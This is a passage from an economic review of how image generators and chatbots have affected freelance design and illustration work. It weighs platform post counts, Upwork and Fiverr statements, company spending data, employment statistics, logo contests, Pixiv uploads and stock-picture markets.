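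The studies also measure different things. Job posts, bids and the value of completed contracts can change by different amounts, as they did in the markets exposed to ChatGPT. The studies cover different tools, too. Demirci and colleagues combined three image generators, while the appendix dealt with the first one. That early tool drew mangled hands and unreadable lettering, so it should have had less effect than the later ones.

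A difference between platforms is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two results. Neither team names its platform, but Demirci and colleagues found 2,712 distinct skill tags and Liu and colleagues found 2,719, in almost the same months, so they may well have used the same site. If so, the same job posts show a fall of 17% or almost none, depending on the method. The early evidence is consistent with some loss of design posts, but it doesn't establish how large the loss was.

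### Short jobs and the jobs that remained

Teutloff and colleagues (2025) studied how demand for skills changed after ChatGPT's launch. They divided the job posts on a large platform into 116 narrow groups and had a language model label each group as substitutable, complementary or unaffected. In substitutable groups, such as writing and translation, demand fell 20% to 50% below the level expected from earlier trends. The drop was largest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine learning work rose by 24%, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

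This study covers design only marginally and bears indirectly on commissions, because its labels describe what a language model can do, and ChatGPT could not make pictures when OpenAI launched it. Short jobs, like the blog pictures and single portraits that the theory expects clients to move to AI first, are quicker to brief and check. The design posts of 2022 and 2023 might have followed this pattern, but Teutloff and colleagues could not test it on images.

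The study also found changes in the level of experience clients asked for. Maria del Rio-Chanona, a co-author, says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* that clients who still need substitutable skills ask for experts less often. Where AI complements the work, they may ask for more expertise. Design includes both kinds of work. A novice could do a small job like preparing a clean vector file from an AI sketch, but art-directing two hundred matching game icons takes experience.

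The jobs that remained after ChatGPT's release were slightly larger and attracted more competition. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, Demirci and colleagues found that the average post drew 8.57% more applications, listed 2.18% more skills and offered a 5.71% higher budget. These figures cover writing and coding jobs, and it is uncertain whether image posts changed in the same way. Liu and colleagues also found about 14% more bids per job in the exposed markets. *The Invisible Hand*, a 2025 study of the platform Freelancer.com, suggests, based on earlier work, that graphic designers may face the same pressure.

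A higher average budget does not necessarily mean that clients are paying more for the same work. If five design jobs pay $50 and five pay $500, the average budget is $275. If four of the $50 jobs then go to AI, the average of the remaining six is $425, which is 55% higher, even though no client has raised a budget and designers as a group have lost $200. An illustrator who lived on $50 portraits would lose most of their income, even though the higher average makes the market look healthier.

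### Design work in 2025 and 2026

The early data end before AI tools allowed editing by conversation, so they cannot show whether clients later moved matching sets and multi-round revisions to AI. The newer numbers lack a proper comparison group. Vollna, a data firm, counted more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025 and found declines in eleven of the twelve main categories, which include design, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Posts for writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27%, and translation by 20%. This general decline could have several causes, such as AI, a weak economy or clients leaving Upwork.

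The decline continued in the first half of 2026, when posts for entry-level freelancers fell by 29.3% and all posts by 19.1%. Huxiu also reports that entry-level jobs made up less than 9% of posts in 2025, down from nearly 15% a year earlier. At that share, they account for at most about one in seven of the posts lost in 2026, so most of the decline was in jobs for more experienced people. This agrees with the early finding that experience did not protect freelancers.

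In 2025, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* described AI substitution as "real, but limited and transitional." On the company's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, however, managers said that AI was clearly hurting client activity on contracts of $500 or less. Most single portraits, simple logos and diagrams cost less than $500. The statement on the earnings call deserves more weight, since the company had no reason to exaggerate the harm.

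The best recent figure on logo work comes from Upwork's monthly hiring report. In December 2025, hiring for branding and logo design on the platform was 21% higher than a year earlier, though 17% lower than in November. Hiring would have fallen over the year if clients had moved all their logo work to ChatGPT. However, one month is weak evidence, and the category combines small logo jobs with complete brand identities. Some of the hiring may also have been for redrawing AI logos as vector files. For generative AI and creative production work, Upwork reports that contract starts rose 90% in a year but earnings per contract fell.

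Researchers outside the platforms have found smaller losses than the raw counts suggest. Siddiq and Zhang estimate that demand for freelancers in AI-exposed fields fell 7%, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. That figure is an average over many occupations, so it is weak evidence about illustrators in particular.

### The OpenAI and Upwork study

In *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published on 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork compared what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do, and tracked demand as AI use grew. They concluded that demand is moving from some services to others, that requests for AI now appear in a wider range of jobs, and that clients bundle tasks differently than before.

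In data to April 2026, fixed-price posts related to AI had budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same subcategory and month, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Together, the differences in rates and hours would mean about 43% more pay per hourly contract over that period, nearly all of it from the extra hours.

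For example, one client might offer $200 for a logo, while another offers $300 for a logo, twenty social media pictures made with an image generator, and a written guide so that staff can make more. The second post is AI-related and has a 50% higher budget, but it also involves more work. A designer who quotes for it as if it were only a logo would earn less per hour than on the first job. The averages also cover all work on Upwork, so the averages for design might differ.

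Makhana Mornings notes that the figures are associations, so they do not show that mentioning AI makes a client pay more. Clients who ask for AI may be larger firms with bigger projects. Adjusting for subcategory makes a large difference to hourly pay. Upwork reported in 2025 that freelancers doing AI-related work earned over 40% more per hour than others, but advertised rates for jobs that mention AI are only 1.5% higher than for similar jobs posted in the same month. The two figures measure different things, but most of the 40% probably came from the kind of work, since AI developers charge more than illustrators.

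OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in the result. OpenAI sells the tool that clients might use to replace a designer, and it benefits when people believe that AI creates better-paid work. Upwork takes a share of every contract and needs freelancers, clients and investors to believe that demand will last. But outside researchers lack the data these companies hold on what people ask ChatGPT to do and what Upwork's clients pay. A study of lost design work would need both sets of data, matched by type of task, and would be more convincing if independent economists could check it.

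### What post counts miss

Online hiring grew quickly during the pandemic, when firms got used to working with people they never met, but some of that growth was temporary. A comparison group accounts for this only if the boom raised all categories equally. Restaurants and shops that moved online in 2021 needed logos, menus and website pictures, and most needed them only once. Design jobs might therefore have fallen more than data entry jobs even without image generators.

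Raw counts of job posts can also hide a relative decline in design work. Bloomberry, a data blog, counted Upwork posts after ChatGPT's release and found increases in most categories, including graphic design. It cited Upwork's 14% revenue growth in a year as evidence that little besides AI was affecting the posts. But the count has no comparison group, and on a growing platform design posts can increase and still grow more slowly than other posts.

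Some clients may also have moved work off the platforms to avoid the fee, in which case illustrators have not lost those jobs. Hui and colleagues cite research which found that freelancers rarely work through several platforms at once and that clients seldom replace online hiring with offline hiring. But that research dates from 2017 and does not rule out a gradual move to direct payment.

Clients can also now have ChatGPT write a detailed brief in a few seconds, so more people may post jobs they do not seriously intend to fill. This would hide part of a decline in real demand. A chatbot may also add skills that the client never thought of. Demirci and colleagues measure complexity by the number of skill tags, and a rise of 2.18% is small enough for AI-written posts to account for it.

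Post counts also omit contract value. In the exposed markets that Liu and colleagues studied, the value of completed contracts fell by more than the number of posts. If design followed the same pattern, counting posts would miss almost a third of the lost income.

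## Prices, client spending and employment

Contract records, company spending and employment figures give more information than job posts about what clients pay, and some cover firms and workers who never use a freelance platform. But most combine designers with other workers, and the broadest leave out most freelancers.

### How clients choose between freelancers

If AI helps weak illustrators more than strong ones, their pictures become more alike, and clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong illustrator. Economists call this commoditization. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested for it on Upwork in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*.

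The sample consists of the 49,610 freelancers whose profiles clients could search in March 2026 and who had listed a job category and started at least one contract in 2022. They account for 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In a typical quarter, about half of the freelancers started no contracts.

Siddiq and Zhang divided the information in each profile into four kinds: the freelancer's description of themselves, their credentials (education, past jobs and portfolio), their reputation on the platform, and their posted hourly rate. For each quarter, they built a model that uses this information to predict how many contracts each freelancer will get. They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors, to measure how much each kind of information adds to the prediction.

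Suppose the average freelancer gets 2 contracts a quarter. For one illustrator, a model using only reputation predicts 3, a model using only price predicts 2.6, and a model using both predicts 3.2. Reputation adds 1 contract to the prediction if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after price, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.8. The Shapley value of price is 0.4. Together they account for the whole difference between 2 and 3.2. With four kinds of information, the calculation takes sixteen models.

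Siddiq and Zhang compared how these values changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 in job categories with more and less AI exposure. In translation, the most exposed category, the combined value of the three skill signals fell by about 7.8% relative to an unexposed category, while the value of price rose by about 1.1%. In the last four quarters of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

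The 7.8% does not measure how much less clients care about skill, because the values must add up to the predicted number of contracts. Contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7%, so some of the values had to fall too. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and emphasize that the value of price rose while the other three fell. But a profile also reveals a person's trade. If clients stop hiring translators, the word "translator" will predict fewer contracts, and the value of self-presentation will drop even if clients still choose the best translator they can find.

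A second test deals with this better because it compares stronger and weaker freelancers directly. In the most exposed category, the gap in contracts between freelancers with strong and weak profiles narrowed by about 6% more than in an unexposed category, and by about 10% more in the last four quarters. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, by about 3% overall, which could be chance, and 8% in the last four quarters.

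Siddiq and Zhang tested whether these patterns could be due to chance by shuffling the exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times. A change in the skill gap as large as the observed late change appeared in about 17% of the shuffles, and a price shift as large as the observed one in about 12%. Both appeared together, in the expected directions, in only 0.5%. The combined pattern is therefore fairly convincing, though neither change is convincing on its own.

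These results do not show that freelancers cut their prices, because the data contain each person's posted rate from March 2026 only. The study measures how well that rate predicts hiring, and 61% of the contracts were for a fixed fee, which may bear little relation to the posted hourly rate.

### How the study scores design

The exposure scores measure the share of an occupation's tasks that a person could do in half the time, at the same quality, with the help of a language model alone. They were not designed for image generators. Siddiq and Zhang had a language model match each Upwork category to an official occupation and gave the category that occupation's score. They then divided the scores by 0.8, the score for translation, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the result multiplied by their main estimate.

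| Upwork category | Original score | Scaled score | Implied fall in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.800 | 1.00 | 7.0% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 0.180 | 0.23 | 1.6% |
| Game art (with NFTs and virtual reality) | 0.167 | 0.21 | 1.5% |
| Illustration | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.5% |
| Logo design and branding | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Graphic design | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0 |

Logo designers are thus part of the comparison group, which is assumed to be unaffected by AI. Yet Demirci and colleagues found that graphic design posts fell by about 18% relative to manual work. If image generators reduced the work available to logo designers, the comparison group declined too, and the 7% figure understates the effect on translators.

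The matching also produces some odd scores. "Branding & Logo Design" scores zero because the language model matched it to graphic designers, while "Branding" alone scores 0.256, higher than game art, because the model matched it to advertising managers.

The study therefore does not estimate effects on design commissions, and only gives reason to suspect that price now matters more there too. Hui and colleagues' finding that top-rated freelancers had no protection from generative AI supports this suspicion. The same contract data already include designers and illustrators, so repeating the analysis with scores for image generators instead of language models could settle the question.

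### More AI design contracts, less pay for each

Upwork's own figures cover work closer to design. In its Future Workforce Index, Upwork (2026) reported that contract starts for generative AI and creative production work rose 90%, while earnings per contract fell 13%. Total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65%.

A change in the mix of jobs can lower average earnings, just as it can raise average budgets. Suppose 100 contracts paid $300 each one year, and 190 paid an average of $261 the next. If the first 100 clients came back and paid $300 again, the 90 new contracts would have averaged about $218. Small new orders, such as retouching AI-generated pictures for a web shop, would lower the average without reducing any existing designer's income.

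Prices and quantities together help to identify why a market changed. When clients want less of a service, both usually fall, as they did for the designers Hui and colleagues followed. When designers can produce it more cheaply, the price falls and clients order more. Upwork's AI creative work fits the second pattern, but cheaper production can't fully explain the growth. A 13% price cut would raise orders by 90% only if the price elasticity of demand were about 4.6, so clients must also have wanted more of this work at any given price.

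The category covers only work that an LLM-based system at Upwork identified as involving AI. If an illustrator lost ten commissions for hand-drawn portraits and gained three jobs fixing generated ones, the category would show growth. Upwork gave no dollar amounts, so the 90% may be growth from a small base. The company's survey of 2,400 skilled workers, which makes up most of the index, is unrelated to these figures.

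Upwork researchers Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu reported in *In-Demand Skills 2026* (2026) that AI image tools have not reduced demand for illustration or image editing. Freelancers' earnings from US clients for AI image generation and editing rose by 95% in 2025, and logo design remained one of the ten largest design skills. American clients therefore still buy logos, but the report doesn't show whether they buy as many, because a skill can keep its rank while spending on every skill falls, and the report gives growth figures only for the fastest-growing skills.

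### Upwork's smallest contracts

In May 2026, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told investors that accelerated AI adoption had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less since late February. Brown said that "simple tasks are getting replaced with AI tools" (MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)).

Erica Gessert, the chief financial officer, gave a more mixed account on the same call. Customers had told Upwork that tariffs, energy prices and interest rates were squeezing them. The weakness was greatest among very small businesses, some of which had turned to AI because money was short. Without AI, a café owner in that position might have paid for a new menu design or might have kept the old one. AI replaces a designer only in the first case, and Upwork's contract data can't distinguish the two.

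Upwork also estimated that AI could do tasks worth about 10% of client spending on the platform, down from 11% a year earlier. Most of that spending is in the smallest jobs. The decline, which Brown presented as good news for the company, happened partly because clients have already stopped ordering tasks exposed to AI. Brown described this as "burning off the platform."

A tenth of spending can also be a much larger share of jobs. If, hypothetically, the exposed work came in $200 jobs and everything else in $2,000 jobs, the exposed tenth would make up more than half of all jobs. A freelancer who depends on small commissions could therefore lose a lot while the platform's total spending barely moves. MarketBeat's transcript contains no separate figure for design. When an analyst asked whether AI had affected new categories, Brown said there had been no big changes.

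Outside counts of entry-level posts, such as the 29.3% fall Vollna reported for early 2026, do not confirm the $500 statement. On Upwork, "entry-level" describes the experience a client wants, not the price of the job, so a $150 portrait may go to an experienced illustrator and a months-long $3,000 data entry job to a beginner. Vollna also counted posts, while Upwork's managers were describing contracts.

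### Fewer clients who each spend more

By the autumn, the remaining contracts were larger on average. Upwork (2026) told investors in November that spending per client over the year had reached a record $5,418, up 8%, that spending per contract had risen 9%, and that the number of contracts worth $100,000 or more had grown 7%. In the previous quarter, the average hourly contract had reached a record 100 hours while the number of active clients fell, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*.

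Few illustrators will ever see a $100,000 contract, and the averages would also rise if small clients simply left.

Fiverr, where designers sell many of the smallest packages, has shrunk faster. Its revenue fell by 10% and its active buyers by 22%, according to The Next Web's *Upwork cuts full-year forecast as AI pressures its marketplace*. If the figures cover comparable periods, revenue per active buyer rose by about 15%. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that the company is now concentrating on more complex projects.

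Some of these buyers may have left because of changes in internet search, which have little to do with image quality. Fiverr's chief executive blames an upheaval in search, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026), and Upwork describes the same problem. Someone who once searched for "cheap logo designer" and clicked on a Fiverr link may now ask a chatbot and never see the link. If that client makes the logo with the chatbot, the designer has lost the job to AI, but if the client uses it to find a local designer, the work has only moved.

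### Company spending on freelancers and AI

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, Stevens's employer, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses. It totals what thousands of Ramp's customers paid from 2021 to 2025 to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

More than half of the companies that had used marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI developers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. For a company that spends $1 million a quarter, that is $5,200 less on marketplace freelancers and $28,500 more on AI, so most of the AI spending must have gone to something other than replacing those freelancers.

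To estimate how much companies substituted AI for freelancers, Stevens compared companies that relied heavily on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT with those that relied on them less. The heaviest users cut freelance spending most and adopted AI earliest. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. In the next group, the figure was 30 cents, but that group's result was statistically significant only in the last quarter.

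The three-cent figure leaves out the time employees spend writing instructions and checking results, which made up nearly all the cost of the generated blog picture in the earlier example. Stevens notes that the data also leave out spending on servers and on engineers to run AI systems.

The companies' initial need for freelancers is a bigger problem. Stevens included only companies that had paid a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022, and ranked them by what they spent in the second. Many would have been in the middle of a project, such as a new website, and would have cut back when they finished it, with or without AI. The companies with the biggest projects would have cut back most. The heaviest users of marketplaces had spent significantly more on them in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending may already have been falling. Stevens acknowledges this but points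 out that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

The study doesn't separate design from other freelance work. An Upwork invoice looks the same whether the company bought a logo or bookkeeping, and Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a summary of the paper, mentions logo design only as an example of freelance work. The data on AI spending leaves out Google, Microsoft, Midjourney and Adobe, so a company that stopped hiring illustrators and subscribed to Midjourney would show a fall in freelance spending and no AI spending.

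Even so, the study uses Ramp's data to track what clients bought after leaving the freelance platforms, which the platforms' own data don't include. Many of these clients were paying AI companies by 2025, though the data don't show whether they used the tools for work they had once hired out.

### Lost jobs in film, media and design

Freelance platforms cover only a small part of the labour market and mostly individual, short-term contracts, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues caution against generalizing from them. Employment statistics cover far more people, but the most common kind counts only jobs on company payrolls. It excludes self-employed illustrators, so it would not change if businesses stopped commissioning logos from them.

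The data journalist Joseph Politano used official US payroll figures to calculate that creative and media industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports that the steepest losses were in graphic design and other digital arts, broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording, while museums and the performing arts grew.

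The title attributes the losses to AI, but the calculation has no comparison group, and the film industry had other problems. Axios (2026) counted 370,000 jobs lost since 2022 in the information sector, a different grouping that includes telecom and data processing. Film and music accounted for about a third of those losses, roughly 120,000 jobs. The end of the streaming boom, mergers and the move of production out of the United States all contributed. If Politano counted the same film and music jobs, they would equal more than half of the 200,000. The streaming bust explains less of the fall in graphic design employment, which is more relevant to commissions.

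California's creative industries lost about 114,000 jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. Researchers at Otis College of Art and Design examined whether AI was the cause in *Creative Disruption* (2026). Using three measures of AI exposure, they found that the most exposed quarter of creative occupations had grown faster than the state's other jobs. Writers, software developers and artists gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. The researchers concluded that AI was not responsible for the decline.

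That conclusion is too strong. Software developers are a large occupation, and growth in their jobs could hide losses among illustrators. The researchers also split the 114,000 lost jobs into those that matched national trends in the economy and in creative industries and the 57,000 specific to California. They showed that AI exposure does not predict the California-specific losses. But if AI eliminated jobs in publishing or advertising nationwide, those losses would fall into the national half, which this comparison leaves out.

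The study's findings make it hard to attribute most of the lost creative jobs to AI. Film and television employment in the state fell by 29.6%. The researchers say this happened because studios made fewer programmes after streaming companies overspent. When a studio cancels a series, designers lose the work on its concept art, posters and title cards without any AI tool taking it over.

### Artists' earnings and hours

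Christos Makridis, a researcher at Arizona State University, found little evidence that generative AI had harmed artists' employment or wages, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). His paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* uses difference-in-differences to compare artistic occupations more and less exposed to language models. It draws on payroll data and on household surveys, which include self-employed people and their earnings.

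Relative earnings in the more exposed occupations barely changed, and rose slightly in some versions of the analysis. Employment results were less stable, and some estimates suggested weaker growth. Working hours changed more clearly than pay. Makridis suggests that artists may be trying more versions and doing more coordination without earning more. Makridis also found that artists used AI mostly for ideas, drafts, learning and basic tasks.

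For illustrators, Makridis's study has the same weakness as Siddiq and Zhang's. Both exposure indexes come from the same research, which rates what language models can do. If Makridis's version also scores visual artists near zero, the comparison is mainly between writers and everyone else, and illustrators are in the group assumed to be unaffected by AI. An equal loss in both groups would then appear as no effect.

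Surveys that ask whether people have work can also miss lost commissions. An illustrator whose orders fall from eight a month to four still counts as employed. Data on earnings and hours would show the loss, but only if the survey included enough illustrators to report their results separately from those of actors, musicians and photographers.

### Job adverts and competition for work

The most optimistic account is *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) from Adobe, which sells Photoshop and the Firefly image generator. The report describes "redistribution rather than replacement" and says that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300.

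The two numbers come from different sources. For September, Adobe's researchers collected about 28,000 postings from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. Indeed then changed its policy, so for April they used about 25,000 postings from the data firm Revelio Labs. The change of source could easily produce an 8% difference, and so could seasonal changes in hiring.

Even if the totals are accurate, the breakdown is less encouraging. The share of postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10% in September to 15% in April, so postings that didn't mention AI rose less than 2%, from about 9,450 to 9,600. Larger companies' share rose from 64% to 69%, so postings from small businesses and solo employers fell about 7%, from about 3,780 to 3,500. Small businesses are also the typical clients for a $400 logo, although job postings don't directly measure commissions.

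The study's interviews and surveys contain more direct evidence on commissions. Several designers told Adobe that they were making fewer social media pictures because some clients now generate their own. They also described growing tolerance for work that is merely acceptable. Demand for advertisements and other high-stakes work held steady, and one art director's clients allowed AI for mock-ups but not for generating people in the final advert. Adobe sells the tools these clients use, so it has no incentive to invent lost commissions. The pattern also matches the theory that clients turn to AI first where flaws do little harm.

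Freelancers may face lower prices even where clients order as much as before, because more people are offering to do the work. Adobe estimates that 12 million Americans are training for creative jobs, about three times the number of current creative professionals and students combined. Three quarters of these trainees consider AI important to their plans, though many will never sell a picture. In Upwork's survey, the share of skilled US workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in one year, though the jump is large enough to suggest that the two samples differed. But designers laid off by studios and agencies can start freelancing within a day, and newcomers with an image generator can offer a $50 portrait without being able to draw. Illustrators who have to charge less because of this competition lose income to AI, even if every client still hires a person.

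## Logo contests, fan art and stock pictures

Contract and payroll records show what designers earned but not what they drew. On some websites, economists can examine the artwork and see which pictures and artists lose out to AI. The main studies cover logo contests, anime-style character art and ready-made stock pictures. Only in the contests does a client write a brief and pay for work that answers it.

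### An early AI logo maker

In a logo contest, a client publishes a brief, designers submit finished ideas, and the winner gets a prize. Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023), in *Threatened by AI*, studied a contest platform that had launched an AI system for simple logos. Clients could use it or hold a contest as before. Maryland Smith's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers’ Jobs* (2022), an account from Viswanathan's university, reports that the system took a significant amount of work away from the lower tier of contests, where prizes are usually smaller.

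Lysyakov and Viswanathan finished the study in 2022, so the logo maker it examined predates ChatGPT and today's image generators. The results are most useful for showing how designers responded when software began doing the cheapest work.

Some designers who had mostly entered contests for simple logos left the platform, while others kept entering those contests. Designers who had also worked on complex logos, or on other kinds of design, moved towards the more complex contests. The sample includes only designers who were active both before and after the launch, so it leaves out anyone who quit immediately.

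Lysyakov and Viswanathan found that successful and unsuccessful designers also reacted differently. Unsuccessful designers, who outnumbered successful ones by about four to one, entered 13% to 15% more contests without changing their designs. Successful designers submitted 30% to 60% more entries within each contest, and their logos became more complex and more emotionally expressive. In one comparison, complexity rose by 17.1% and emotional content by 9.81%.

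Designers earned nothing for the extra work unless they won. If a successful designer drew 30% to 60% more logos and won the same prizes as before, pay per logo fell by 23% to 38%.

### Hundreds of entries for one prize

Contests have since become far more crowded. On Freelancer.com, which hosts both contests and ordinary projects, the average contest drew 722 entries in the second quarter of 2025, 113% more than a year earlier (Freelancer, 2025). That puts the earlier average at about 339. By the first quarter of 2026 the average had reached 862, so an average entry's chance of winning had fallen by more than half in less than two years.

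Bids on ordinary projects grew much more slowly, by 30.2% in the year to mid-2025. Image generators could explain the difference, because a contest entry is a finished picture rather than a price and a proposal, and a picture that used to take hours to make now takes seconds.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, attribute the surge to generative AI, though their evidence is only that competition rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. They note that the organiser has to evaluate every entry. At ten seconds each, 722 logos take about two hours, which costs the organiser $80 at $40 an hour.

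Their paper gives a mathematical model of a contest whose organiser shortlists the ablest contestants before anyone starts work. To get the best winning entry, the organiser should admit two people and give the whole prize to the winner. When there are many contestants, the best entry is then a third better than in an open contest, and everyone outside the shortlist does no unpaid work. But the organiser must be able to rank ability in advance, which is harder for logos, which are judged by the client's taste, than for contests with a measurable score.

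Contest platforms have responded with rules on generative AI. 99designs bans it from contests for logos, illustrations and icons because it treats AI output as third-party material, and lets clients decide in other categories (*Can I use generative AI in Design Contests?*). 48hourslogo lets clients accept or refuse AI entries in logo contests. A ban can protect designers from rivals who use generators, but it can't stop clients from generating a logo instead of holding a contest.

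### Character art on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest website for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users. Much of the work there is fan art, which shows characters from existing games, comics and television series. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which specialized in this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

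*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) is a difference-in-differences study comparing 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists on Pixiv, all of whom had posted before the launch. Comic artists are the comparison group because comics need consistent characters from picture to picture, which the AI tools of 2022 could not provide. The data run from April 2021 to March 2023. Pixiv requires artists to label AI pictures and checks the labels with its own detection software.

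Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The average illustrator posted about 1.56 pictures a month, so this is a loss of roughly two pictures a year. Uploads by the two groups had followed similar trends in the months before the launch, which supports the comparison.

Fewer than 0.5% of these illustrators used AI for most of their later posts, although some may have used it for sketches without saying so. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of the AI pictures, and those who relied on AI averaged 15 posts a month. The study's totals imply that these newcomers added roughly 115,000 posts a month to Pixiv, while established illustrators posted about 40,000 fewer.

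The most prolific 1% of illustrators, who had posted about twelve or more pictures a month, reduced their uploads by about 15%. The least active half increased theirs by about 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. Earlier studies of popular or highly productive artists found falls of 21% to 38%, which are probably too high for artists in general.

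### Why some characters lost more

Kim and colleagues sorted Pixiv's pictures by franchise, such as Pokémon or Naruto, to see whether competition from AI explained the decline. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for the comics *Jujutsu Kaisen* and *Detective Conan*. Kim and colleagues suggest that franchises differ in how many pictures are available for training, how strictly their owners enforce copyright, and whether someone has built an AI model for them.

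Illustrators' uploads fell more where the ratio was higher, and so did attention, measured by the bookmarks viewers use to save pictures. The estimates imply that if AI users added one picture of a franchise for every two that illustrators had been posting, illustrators' uploads fell about 7% further than in a franchise with no AI pictures, and bookmarks per picture fell about 45% further. The link between the ratio and uploads could be chance (p = 0.075), but the link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be.

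This is probably because viewers search by character. Someone looking for a *Genshin Impact* character finds AI and hand-drawn pictures in the same results, so each hand-drawn picture gets less attention. Across all franchises, bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Part of that gap may have another cause, because illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute this earlier divergence to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022, which may have led comic artists to advertise their work.

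The result matters for commissions because game players and authors usually want pictures of their own characters. Original works had the second-highest ratio after *Genshin Impact*. Among established artists, 40.5% of AI illustrations showed original subjects, compared with 26.5% of other illustrations. A franchise owner's strict copyright enforcement does not help illustrators who draw original characters.

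Illustrators in the areas most crowded with AI pictures slightly changed what they posted. The most exposed 15% cut their use of tags favoured in AI posts from about 20% of all their tags to about 18%, while less exposed illustrators used these tags a little more. Tags are the labels, such as "black hair", that viewers search for. Kim and colleagues could not collect the pictures, so an illustrator may have drawn the same things and labelled them differently.

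The most exposed illustrators also drew from more franchises. The increase was about 0.06 franchises per person per month, or one extra franchise for every seventeen illustrators. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a way of spreading risk, because AI users are less likely to crowd into all of an artist's subjects at once.

### Uploads and paid orders

Uploads to Pixiv can fall without a fall in commissions. Most posts there are unpaid, and artists use them to attract people who may later buy a subscription, a book or a commissioned picture. An illustrator with more commissions might have less time to post. Artists may also post less to keep their work out of AI training data, as earlier research found photographers did.

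To get closer to paid work, Kim and colleagues looked at commercial artists, defined as those with links to sites that sell subscriptions, books or requests in more than half of their posts. Only 2.33% of illustrators met this definition. Relative to comic artists of the same kind, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3% and other illustrators' by 9.4%. This suggests that AI hurt professionals more, but commercial comic artists also posted more after the launch, which widens the gap. The regression coefficients give the following changes when all four groups share one baseline.

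| Group | Change in uploads relative to non-commercial comic artists |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial illustrators | −9.4% |
| Commercial illustrators | −3.9% |
| Commercial comic artists | +12.1% |

Most of the 14.3% therefore comes from growth among commercial comic artists. Commercial illustrators did better than other illustrators, so the upload figures are poor evidence that paid illustrators lost more than hobbyists.

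The loss of bookmarks is more worrying for these artists. A picture that fewer people save brings in fewer potential clients, and the effect on orders might not appear within the six months after the launch that the study covers. Pixiv takes a 10% commission on paid requests, so it has the records that would settle the question, but the study did not include them.

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) uses data on paid orders to compare the markets for anime art and wallpaper on a Chinese platform before and after NovelAI's image generator was leaked. Orders and total revenue for anime art rose, mostly because individuals ordered more pictures for personal use. Commercial orders contributed less to the increase. Established artists gained more than newcomers.

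This seems to contradict the Pixiv results, but artists on the Chinese platform may have used the leaked tool to work faster and charge less, whereas hardly any established artists on Pixiv posted AI pictures. Revenue could also have risen while artists earned less per picture. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12% of the manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers who responded said AI had reduced their income in the past year, and some had lost contracts to it, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. The evidence fits a market in which many hobbyists order more cheap portraits and a minority of professionals lose clients.

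### A stock-picture site that admitted AI

Stock-picture sites sell ready-made images. A journalist writing about fuel prices can search for a picture of a woman filling up a car and download one within a minute. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large platform where buyers subscribe and every picture costs the same. The artist receives 33% of the price, or about $1 on a plan that offers ten pictures for $30.

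In December 2022, the platform announced that it would admit AI pictures if sellers labelled them. The policy did not apply to pictures of real brands, which gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They treated 1,841 search terms, such as "road rage", as separate markets and compared the 395 markets for brands with the rest. The data cover about 3.28 million pictures by 62,124 artists.

Goldberg presented revised results in May 2026, which the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) summarizes. Both versions measure changes in the markets open to AI relative to the markets for brands.

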